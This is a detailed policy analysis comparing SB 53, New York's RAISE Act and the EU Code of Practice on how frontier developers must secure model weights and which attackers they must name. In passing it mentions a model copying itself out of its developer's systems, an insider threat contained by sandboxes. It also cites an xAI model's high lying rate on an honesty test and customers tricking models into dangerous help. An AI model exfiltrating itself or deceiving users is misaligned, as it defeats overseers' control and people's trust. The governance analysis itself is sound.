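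The best evidence that the law has encouraged weak promises is Anthropic's decision to keep two documents, a compliance framework and a voluntary policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company policies, Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy. She argues that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

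Anthropic says the voluntary policy describes best practice, even where that goes beyond what regulators require. A company would probably trim its ambitions if they all became legal obligations, so keeping them in a separate document may preserve them. But SB 53 does not make that document binding.

That drawback appeared within two months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a substantially rewritten version of the policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Gallagher reports that the new version dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. SB 53's rule that a developer must justify material changes within 30 days did not apply, because the policy was not Anthropic's framework under the law. Anthropic still defended the change publicly, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*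 that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. These pledges did not cover the security of weights, and competition explains the retreats at least as well as SB 53 does. Still, the retreats show that companies revise safety commitments that become expensive, and defending weights against a state is very expensive.

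Vague wording in a safety policy can help a company in a dispute. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, and the group argued that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. According to Gallagher, it called the policy's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was clear.

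Three months later OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for legal compliance and another for its broader approach. The accusation may not have prompted this change, since the new document also covers the EU code.

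A case from xAI shows the opposite risk, that a precise promise makes a company easy to catch. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the problem by comparing the two numbers, and a company's lawyers would notice that a precise promise makes this possible.

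### The case that publication pushes the other way

Supporters of SB 53 expect publicity to counteract the incentive. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. It later argued that the law would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified.

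Because SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework, journalists, customers and researchers can compare them, and a company with an unusually weak one may be embarrassed. The annual review forces someone in the company to reread the security section. OpenAI has committed to an assessment every 12 months that considers new best practices and incidents elsewhere in the industry, and to publishing a log of material changes with its reasons. If it removed approval by several people from its list of controls, it would have to announce and justify the change.

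There is some evidence for this effect. OpenAI's list includes controls that outsiders can cite against the company, and the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both grade or track what companies publish. But companies published safety policies voluntarily before SB 53, and the EU code also covers weight security, so it is hard to attribute the published detail to the California law.

The law requires "a justification" for a material change but does not say what counts as a good one, so a developer could write that its competitors promise less. More importantly, the rule protects only promises that a developer has already made. A company that knows it will have to publicly defend weakening its promises has one more reason to start with modest ones, so the rule may make strong frameworks rarer as well as longer-lasting.

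Publishing security practices also works only if someone can tell whether a company follows them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state relies on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Security practices are among the hardest for outsiders to observe, so readers can compare what two developers promise about protecting their model weights but will rarely know whether either does what it promised.

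So far, developers' incentive to promise little looks stronger than the pressure of publicity. Two leading developers have put their legal commitments in a separate document, and OpenAI's document does not specify an outside attacker. But this evidence covers less than a year, and none of it shows a developer weakening a promise about securing model weights that SB 53 had made binding.

### What the state will review each year

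By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, and the Legislature would have to pass an amendment to change them.

This review does not cover the security clause. The department must consider developments relevant to the law's purposes, so it could mention a theft of weights or a new security standard in its report, but the law does not direct it to recommend changes to the ten matters a framework must cover. Similarly, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, but not specify what a developer's security had to withstand.

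The state will also publish two anonymized annual reports from 2027, one on safety incidents and one on whistleblowers' complaints. Neither has to include an assessment of whether developers' security practices are adequate. The only regular review of those practices that SB 53 requires is each developer's review of its own framework.

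## New York's RAISE Act: the first text and its replacement

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The vote was 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. The bill, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had a security clause that shared much of its wording with SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December only after legislators had agreed to replace it. The replacement contains SB 53's security clause almost word for word.

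### A minimum standard inside a definition

The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a developer had to implement and publish a safety and security protocol. The Act's definition required the protocol to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for frontier models within the developer's control. "If successfully implemented", these had to "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

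Because the clause was part of a definition, a document that fell short of it would not have counted as a protocol. A developer that published a plan to guard its weights with one shared password, and followed the plan exactly, would satisfy SB 53. Under New York's first text, the attorney general could have argued that the plan did not appropriately reduce the risk, so the developer had no valid protocol.

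The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the text similarly in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025). He found few requirements for the protocol beyond appropriately reducing the risk, spelling out the tests and putting someone in charge. He thought a company could write a flippant protocol, but that the attorney general could then sue before any harm occurred.

The standard applied to the protocol as written, assuming it was carried out successfully. A theft would therefore not have proved the protocol inadequate. If staff ignored good controls, the developer would have broken its separate duty to implement the protocol.

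Separately from the protocol, the developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Neither provision mentioned cybersecurity, but the Act defined critical harm to include harm that a developer's "storage" of a model materially enabled. Poor protection of stored weights could therefore have counted against a developer under the safeguards duty. The deployment ban would have been harder to apply to theft, because the attorney general would have had to show that deploying the model created the risk.

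These duties were tied to deployment, which included the developer's own use of a model but excluded training and evaluation, so a company building its first frontier model needed no protocol until the model was finished. SB 1047 would have required protections before training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, had closed this gap by requiring a protocol from any company about to pass the spending threshold through training.

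Legislators removed that provision before the vote, along with annual independent audits and a rule that the protocol state its requirements with "sufficient detail and specificity" for a third party to check them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the audits among the Act's duties, but the text Hochul signed omits them.

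### "Sophisticated actors" without a definition

SB 1047 referred to "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" and defined "advanced persistent threats". New York's legislators kept only "sophisticated actors", which their Act does not define, although it defines fourteen other terms, including "model weight" and "knowledge distillation".

SB 1047 defined "advanced persistent threat," and a court would probably have expected "other" sophisticated actors to be roughly comparable. New York's phrase lacks that point of comparison. In the ordinary sense, a gifted hacker with no money and an intelligence service with $1 billion to spend are both sophisticated. On RAND's scale, the phrase could begin as low as SL2, whose attacker is one capable professional, and it has no upper limit.

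The word "actors" could include foreign states. The Act defines "person" to cover individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so had the clause said sophisticated "persons", a developer might have been able to argue that it excluded intelligence services.

New York's clause was clearer than SB 1047's about what a developer had to do against such attackers, because it used the verb "reduce" where SB 1047 used "prevent". A laboratory that could not keep out a determined state service could have complied by making a theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect. The complaint against SB 1047 that no company can keep such attackers out therefore has much less force against New York's clause. However, the clause's only guide to how much reduction was enough was the word "appropriately".

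The phrase applied to "misuse" as well as unauthorized access, so it could include a skilled customer who tricks a released model into helping with a weapon.

However, the definition of critical harm weakened the reference to sophisticated actors. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through certain weapons or a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

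A thief who uses stolen weights to build a weapon is such a person. The more capable the thief, the more easily the developer could have argued that no reasonable security measure would have made a difference. Because the security clause covered only access "leading to critical harm", this argument could have excluded the strongest attackers from a clause that expressly mentioned sophisticated ones. The attorney general could have replied that "mitigated" is a low bar, which a measure that delayed the thief or raised the alarm would have met.

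### The governor's rewrite

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators then pass a second one to amend it. These "chapter amendments" can be technical or can weaken the bill substantially, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

In the second week of December 2025, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the entire RAISE Act and replaced it with language from SB 53. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that the draft turned the "protocol" into a "framework" describing a developer's general approach. A source summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it," according to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

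City & State obtained the draft and confirmed in *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that it was nearly verbatim SB 53. Its sources expected Hochul to veto the bill if this was her final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy. The veto threat rests on anonymous accounts, and Hochul's spokesperson did not directly address it.

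Industry groups had been asking for alignment with California. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that matching laws in the two states would create a national standard. Dayen pointed out that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no impact on government decisions.

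Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo of 19 December, writing that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She then announced an agreement on "certain clarifications", including a requirement that developers publish frameworks with "standardized criteria".

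Her complaint fits the security clause well, because a developer could not have worked out from "appropriately reduce" and "sophisticated actors" how much security the clause required. But the passages that lawyers have quoted from the memo concern the bill's obligations in general and do not mention cybersecurity or attackers, so they are not evidence that she objected to this clause in particular.

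The remedy also did little to make the duty more specific. The agreement withdrew the obligation to reach any level of protection, although legislators could have answered the complaint by stating which attackers a developer had to withstand or which controls it needed. The "standardized criteria" became SB 53's ten headings, which set the topics a developer writes about but let it choose its own level of security. Earlier in the year, the legislature had weakened its own position by removing the rule that a protocol be specific enough for outsiders to check.

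The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory. They had negotiated additions to the governor's draft, including faster incident reports and a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Bores said in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that they had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists "cybersecurity to prevent model theft" among the topics that developers' plans must cover. The agreed text requires developers to describe their practices to "secure" weights but does not require those practices to succeed.

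The published accounts of the negotiation cover the deployment ban, the spending threshold, incident reports and fines, but none lists the reference to sophisticated actors among the sponsors' losses. The reference seems to have disappeared because the governor's office replaced the whole article, without a public argument over the phrase.

Gounardes introduced the replacement in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The first text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. It may therefore have nominally applied for eight days before the replacement moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

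### What the replacement removed

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the first text and replaces it with a new article. The table shows the changes that affect security.

| | First text | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with a security duty | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
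| What the developer must describe | "Reasonable" protections against access and misuse | Practices to secure unreleased model weights |
| Test of the protections | They must "appropriately reduce the risk" | None |
| Attackers mentioned | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Separate duty to implement safeguards | Yes, "appropriate" ones | None |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | None |

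The largest loss was the requirement that a developer's protections reduce risk. Without it, a developer can comply by describing weak practices and following them, as under SB 53. The reference to sophisticated actors depended on that requirement for most of its effect, because it identified the attackers the protections had to make less likely to succeed. If legislators had kept the requirement and dropped the reference, the attorney general could still have argued that the risk from a state intelligence service counted. Keeping only the reference would have required developers merely to write about such attackers.

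The first text's safeguards duty and deployment ban would have mattered most for a developer that had a good protocol but a dangerous model. Both would have let the attorney general ask whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, however good the protocol was. Under the replacement, the state can ask whether a developer described its practices in enough detail, followed them and made truthful statements about them.

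The new threshold also changes which companies have a security duty. A young company that had spent $1 billion on training but earned little would have had one under the first text and has none under the second, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief. The replacement drops the first text's separate rule for models made by knowledge distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. According to Lapowsky, the sponsors had included that rule to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

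### "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" security

The sponsors did win a change to the sentence that introduces the ten headings. New York's framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them, while California's "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). New York thus restored part of what California lost when its Assembly removed "in specific detail" from the draft of SB 53.

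The change of verb matters because a company can approach something without doing much about it. "We take a layered, risk-based approach to protecting model weights" arguably describes how a company approaches security, but it gives almost no information about how the company handles it, such as who can approve access, how the company limits copying, and what happens when an alarm goes off. The phrase "in detail" makes it even harder for a company to offer only a slogan.

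As in California, the developer must comply with its framework, so a more detailed framework contains more promises that the attorney general can enforce. For example, New York's attorney general could object that the line in OpenAI's Californian framework saying access "may be monitored and logged" does not describe how OpenAI handles such access.

Not all lawyers have noticed the difference. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' frameworks as "identical", which is true of the ten headings. A developer that writes one framework to New York's standard will probably satisfy both states, but reusing a thin Californian framework is risky in New York.

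The stronger wording still does not require developers to specify an attacker tier. A developer could describe every lock, log and approval rule without stating whom it expects them to stop. The attorney general might argue that a detailed account of securing weights against "external parties" has to identify those parties, but the clause is about practices, and a list of practices is a natural way to comply. Adding the three words "including sophisticated actors" to the end of the clause would have obliged each developer to explain in detail what it does about such attackers, without prescribing any level of protection.

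The law's redaction rules make the added detail less useful to the public. A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the details of how it guards its weights are an obvious candidate. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. The first text also allowed redactions but entitled the attorney general to see the protocol on request with only the redactions that federal law required. The replacement contains no such right for frameworks, although the new office may consider requiring developers to submit them.

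## EU AI Act Article 55 and the Code of Practice: adequate protection against attackers the provider names

Unlike SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act requires developers to reach a level of protection. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or mention an attacker. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, under which each provider names the attackers that its security should stop.

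The Act also covers smaller models and companies than the American laws do. It presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. A company that earns too little to have a security duty in California or New York would have one in the EU if it offered a model with systemic risk there.

### What recital 115 adds to "adequate"

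EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. Courts use them to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 115 of the AI Act says cybersecurity protection should "duly consider" accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft.

Some of the events the recital lists involve no attacker. An engineer who copies the weights into a public storage folder by mistake has leaked the model. An employee who thinks everyone should have the model and posts it online has released it without authorisation. "Circumvention of safety measures" covers customers who trick a model into giving dangerous help, which SB 53's clause on unreleased weights does not cover. A lone amateur or an intelligence service could steal the model. The recital therefore lists what could go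 wrong but does not specify how strong an attacker a provider should prepare for.

The recital lists things a provider might secure, from weights to servers, and calls for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". As in SB 1047, the protection must increase with the danger of the model. But SB 1047 also used "reasonable", which left room for cost and feasibility, while Article 55(1)(d) and the recital mention neither. EU authorities have to act proportionately, so a provider could still argue that stronger protection was too expensive or impossible, but it would have less support in the text than under SB 1047.

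The recital also extends protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". An EU provider should therefore normally protect a model during training, since a nearly finished model is worth almost as much to a thief as a finished one.

### The Security Goal

The AI Act provides for codes of practice that spell out duties like this one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to write the Code. In the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have nevertheless confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows it therefore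 has a strong argument that it complies, but could still be found in breach.

Commitment 6 of the chapter repeats the Act's phrase, "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and adds that the protection must make the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". Under a different commitment, the provider must set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and stop developing or selling a model that fails them. Security is therefore adequate under the Code when it reduces the risk of theft to a level that the provider has defined and justified. Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

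Under Measure 6.1, each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security should protect against. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reprints the final text, these include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting this goal, the signatory must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

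The EU regime is the only one of the four that requires a developer to state in writing which attackers it is defending against. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its security measures without naming any. A signatory to the Code of Practice must also count its own staff among the potential attackers. Because its security goal must reflect expected capabilities, a company that expects its next model to find serious software vulnerabilities cannot base the goal on a current model that writes passable code.

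However, the categories are broad. Non-state outsiders range from the amateurs in RAND's SL1 to the criminal syndicates in its SL3. A signatory could copy the measure's wording into its Security Goal and claim to have complied. The AI Office could reply that repeating a category does not "specify" a threat actor. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the measure would achieve nothing. But the measure does not require figures for attackers' skill, staff or money.

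A company can set a definite security goal, as METR's sample framework does by adopting RAND's SL3. The Code allows this but does not require it.

### Objectives the provider must meet and controls it may replace

Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" security measures that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix contains 25 objectives in five groups and pairs each objective with at least one control. It uses the term "parameters" for weights.

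| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | An example | Default control for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Reduce the risk of social engineering, such as emails that trick staff | Filtering email for suspicious links and attachments |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | Prevent copying to devices the company does not manage | Access management, with an alert when someone copies weights to such a device |
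| Software with access to weights | 4 | Reduce the risk that someone extracts the weights | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
| Checking that security works | 7 | Find gaps in network and physical access | Frequent simulated attacks |

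A signatory may depart from a default control, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently, but it must then use another measure that achieves the same objective.

One objective in the Code of Practice is to prevent unauthorised access to model weights "during transport and at rest", meaning while they move between machines or sit on a disk. The default control is to encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module.

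Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can restore it. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for any attacker to try, so a thief has to find the key. A Trusted Platform Module is a security chip that holds keys in a form that ordinary software cannot simply read out. Someone who steals a disk from a server gets only a scrambled file, because the key is in a chip on the server.

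A company with thousands of servers might prefer to keep its keys in a few central hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that let authorised servers use a key. This departs from the default of keeping keys on a Trusted Platform Module, but someone who steals a disk still has no key, so the company could reasonably argue that it has achieved the objective. If it saved the key in a file on the same disk, the objective would fail even if the encryption were just as strong, because the thief would get the key too.

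The default control requires that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", but "as appropriate" seems to allow exceptions to "always". A provider might cite it to leave a copy unencrypted inside a guarded room with no network connection. The provider would then have to explain what stops an employee who works in the room from stealing the copy.

The case of that employee also shows why the objectives depend on the Security Goal. No company can fully achieve "prevention of unauthorised access" if the phrase is read literally. Whether an alternative control achieves the objective depends on which attackers it has to stop. Central hardware modules may defeat a criminal group, but an intelligence service might bribe the administrator who runs them or tamper with the devices before delivery. Appendix 4 does not specify which attackers count, so the provider's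 own Security Goal has to. A provider that sets a modest goal makes each of the 25 objectives easier to meet.

Encrypting stored weights also gives only partial protection, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The appendix has separate objectives for that stage. One default is to decrypt weights only into memory that does not keep data permanently. Another is confidential computing, in which the processor isolates data even from the machine's operator, though signatories need to use it only "as appropriate".

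Measure 6.2 also lets a signatory phase in its controls as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense for an early version that can do little harm, but the signatory decides when the model has become capable enough to need all of the controls.

### Explaining the choice to the AI Office

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures in place and how they meet the goal. It also covers how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance (the Code's example is RAND's report on securing model weights). If the signatory has replaced a default control, it must justify the alternative.

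Measure 7.3 requires a provider to explain how its security meets its Security Goal, but not why it chose that goal. A company that aims to stop only petty criminals could meet this requirement by explaining how it stops them. Measure 7.2 partly closes this gap by requiring the report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks, including theft, are acceptable. A company with a very low Security Goal would therefore have to explain why it can accept the risk from stronger thieves. This requirement probably gives the AI Office its best argument against a weak goal.

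The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the company has assumed that criminal groups cannot yet automate most of a break-in, it should list their gaining that ability as such a condition. It must update the report when a listed condition occurs, or when a serious incident at the company or involving a similar model gives it reason to think the justification has failed. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

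The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but not always before release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks but need not include the Security Goal. The provider's framework, which describes in general terms what security each tier of risk calls for, reaches the AI Office earlier.

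The public may never read the fuller documents that the AI Office receives, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary. OpenAI names no outside attacker in its public summary, the Frontier Governance Framework, although it has signed the Code and must name one in the Security Goal it gives the AI Office. SB 53 instead relies on the public to read a document that may contain little information.

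This secrecy may reduce one of the incentives to make weak promises under SB 53. A company that tells only a regulator which attackers it can stop does not have to defend the statement to journalists or show thieves where its defences end. But the AI Office can hold the company to what it has written, so a cautious lawyer would still prefer a low goal.

### How the RAND SL3 minimum appeared and disappeared

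The Code went through three public drafts, and two of them set an attacker tier. The first draft, which the Commission released on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024)), had none. Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a provider would have described its security measures in its framework and matched them to the severity of the risk. These "could entail" measures such as access control and protection of weights in storage. Apart from screening for insider threats, the draft mentioned no attackers. The drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models at different levels of severity.

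Five weeks later, on 19 December 2024, the drafters published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It proposed committing signatories to thwart theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with RAND's SL3. It also listed many controls that a signatory's security "will include", and proposed a target of applying them to 100% of copies of unreleased weights. It "encouraged" signatories that expected state attackers to go to SL4 or above. The drafters explained that they were responding to requests for more concrete measures, believed this level of security was appropriate, and expected feedback on it.

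The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Commitment II.7 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did set SL3 as a minimum, requiring protection against "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries" that met "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". Five of the measures under the commitment repeated this minimum, for areas from general security practices to insider threats.

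The draft was also stricter about state attackers than its predecessor. Signatories now had to implement security in line with at least SL4 if they "reasonably foresee" threats from "RAND OC4-level adversaries". OC4 is RAND's label for the class of attacker that SL4 is meant to stop, so a provider that foresaw such an attacker would have known what its security had to withstand.

In exchange, the drafters let providers choose their own security measures as long as those measures reached SL3. Respondents had objected that the second draft was too prescriptive, so the third turned most of the listed measures into "illustrative examples".

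The final text reversed this arrangement.

| Text | Attackers named | Minimum level | Status of the controls | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None, apart from insider threats | None | Examples | Not mentioned |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | In line with SL3 | Required | SL4 or above encouraged if the provider expects them |
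| Third draft, March 2025 | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries and insiders, both human and AI | At least SL3 or equivalent | Examples | At least SL4 if the provider reasonably foresees OC4 attackers |
| Final text, July 2025 | Non-state external threats, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | None; the provider sets its own goal | Required unless the provider uses an equivalent | Only as "other expected" actors |

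The third draft of the Code of Practice specified the attackers that providers had to protect against and let providers choose the security measures, whereas the final text lists the measures and lets providers specify the attackers.

Little of SL3 remains in the final wording. Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 do not refer to any RAND level. The RAND report remains as an example of guidance in the Model Report, where a provider describes "the extent to which" its measures align with such guidance. A provider could meet this requirement by reporting that its measures align poorly. Every Security Goal must include non-state outsiders and insiders, who are recognisably the attackers of SL3. But the final wording omits "well-resourced and motivated", so the outsiders could be amateurs.

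SL3 has had more influence on the list of controls. Drafters aiming at SL3 wrote most of the defaults in Appendix 4. Several of these, including background checks, limits on the number of people with direct access, and hardened interfaces, address the problem that separates SL3 from SL2 on RAND's scale, an employee who copies the weights. A signatory that rigorously applied all the defaults might come close to SL3 whatever its Security Goal.

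The weak point is "rigorously", because most of the controls have no numbers. Appendix 4 lists output rate limiting as a way to harden interfaces but does not set a limit. A thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in a day under a limit of one terabyte a day, but would need nearly three years under a limit of one gigabyte a day. A provider could claim to have implemented the control with either limit. A provider with SL3 as its minimum would have had to work out which limit defeats ten professionals working for several months.

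The final text also relaxed outside checks. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. Appendix 4 of the final text makes independent review an objective only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team can largely assess itself.

However, the chapter's first recital acknowledges, as a general principle, that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art. The third draft had applied this requirement directly to security. If leading developers reach SL3 or SL4, the AI Office could use the recital to argue that a less secure developer's measures are not appropriate. This argument would rest on a comparison with competitors, so it would be of little use if all of them were insecure.

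In the statement they published with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs did not explain why SL3 was removed. They referred in general terms to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The third draft recorded a complaint that the Code was too prescriptive, but that complaint was about the controls, not the attacker tier.

### Whether a state is an "expected" attacker

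The final text mentions states only in the phrase "non-state external threats". Whether a Security Goal must cover foreign intelligence services depends on the phrase "other expected threat actors".

The wording favours including state attackers. Once a provider has covered non-state outsiders and insiders of every kind, "other" can refer to almost no one but states. Rival companies and criminal gangs are non-state outsiders, and Appendix 4 treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. The drafting history supports the same reading, since the second draft referred to providers that "expect to face" theft attempts by state-level adversaries. The chapter's recitals also call for interpretation in light of its purpose, the reduction of systemic risk, and theft by a hostile state is one of the clearest ways for a dangerous model to escape its developer's control.

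A provider that wanted to leave state attackers out of its list would rely on the word "expected". The third draft used "reasonably foresee", which could lead a regulator to ask what a sensible company would have foreseen, whereas "expected" could mean whatever this particular company expects. The provider could also argue that, by deleting the SL4 requirement, the drafters showed they no longer wanted to impose state-level security on anyone.

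That argument would also imply that the drafters no longer wanted protection against criminals, since they deleted the SL3 minimum as well, but the final text names non-state outsiders. They more likely meant to remove fixed levels without narrowing the range of attackers. A company's own documents may also settle which attackers it expects. Anthropic's voluntary security standard of 2025 covered some state programmes, so Anthropic could hardly have told the AI Office that it did not expect any state to attack.

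The better reading is therefore that a provider of one of the most capable models has to address state attackers in its Security Goal, unless it can explain why no state attacker would be interested in its model. A small provider whose model barely passes the computing threshold might be able to explain that.

A provider that names states as attackers still has to decide how much security it needs, because state attackers appear at both SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale. Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the Security Goal, so a company that listed "state actors" without qualification would be promising to stop operations that RAND thought nobody could reliably stop in 2024. An honest company would have to limit which state operations it promises to stop, as Anthropic did in its voluntary standard. Its Model Report would then have to justify accepting the risk beyond that limit. The third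 draft set the first such limit for all providers, at OC4. The final text lets each provider set its own, so two providers with equally dangerous models may set different limits.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, a decision it announced on 31 July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025), so it is bound by the Security Goal like the other signatories.

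According to TechInformed, Meta rejected the whole Code, calling it too restrictive, and no Chinese company was among the early signatories. Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once anyone can download its weights, so these absences affect weight security mainly for models whose weights a company keeps private, and for other models in the months before release.

The list of signatories does not show how many companies have written a Security Goal. Several signatories are small or build models well behind the frontier. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Providers without systemic-risk models may sign the chapter voluntarily, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

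A provider that does not sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55 and demonstrate this through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". For security, it then has only the Act's word "adequate" to work from. It does not have to write a Security Goal, follow Appendix 4 or justify each departure from it. But it has to persuade the AI Office that its protection is enough, and it is hard to see how it could do so without saying which attackers it protects against. A certificate under a general security standard would help to show that the company manages its security systematically, but not which attackers it can stop, since such standards leave much of that to the company.

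The AI Office will also be able to compare a non-signatory's security measures with the signatories' reports. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to secure their models, and as a "minimum standard of practice". If the AI Office also treats the chapter as a minimum, a non-signatory that falls short of Appendix 4 will have to explain why its protection is still adequate.

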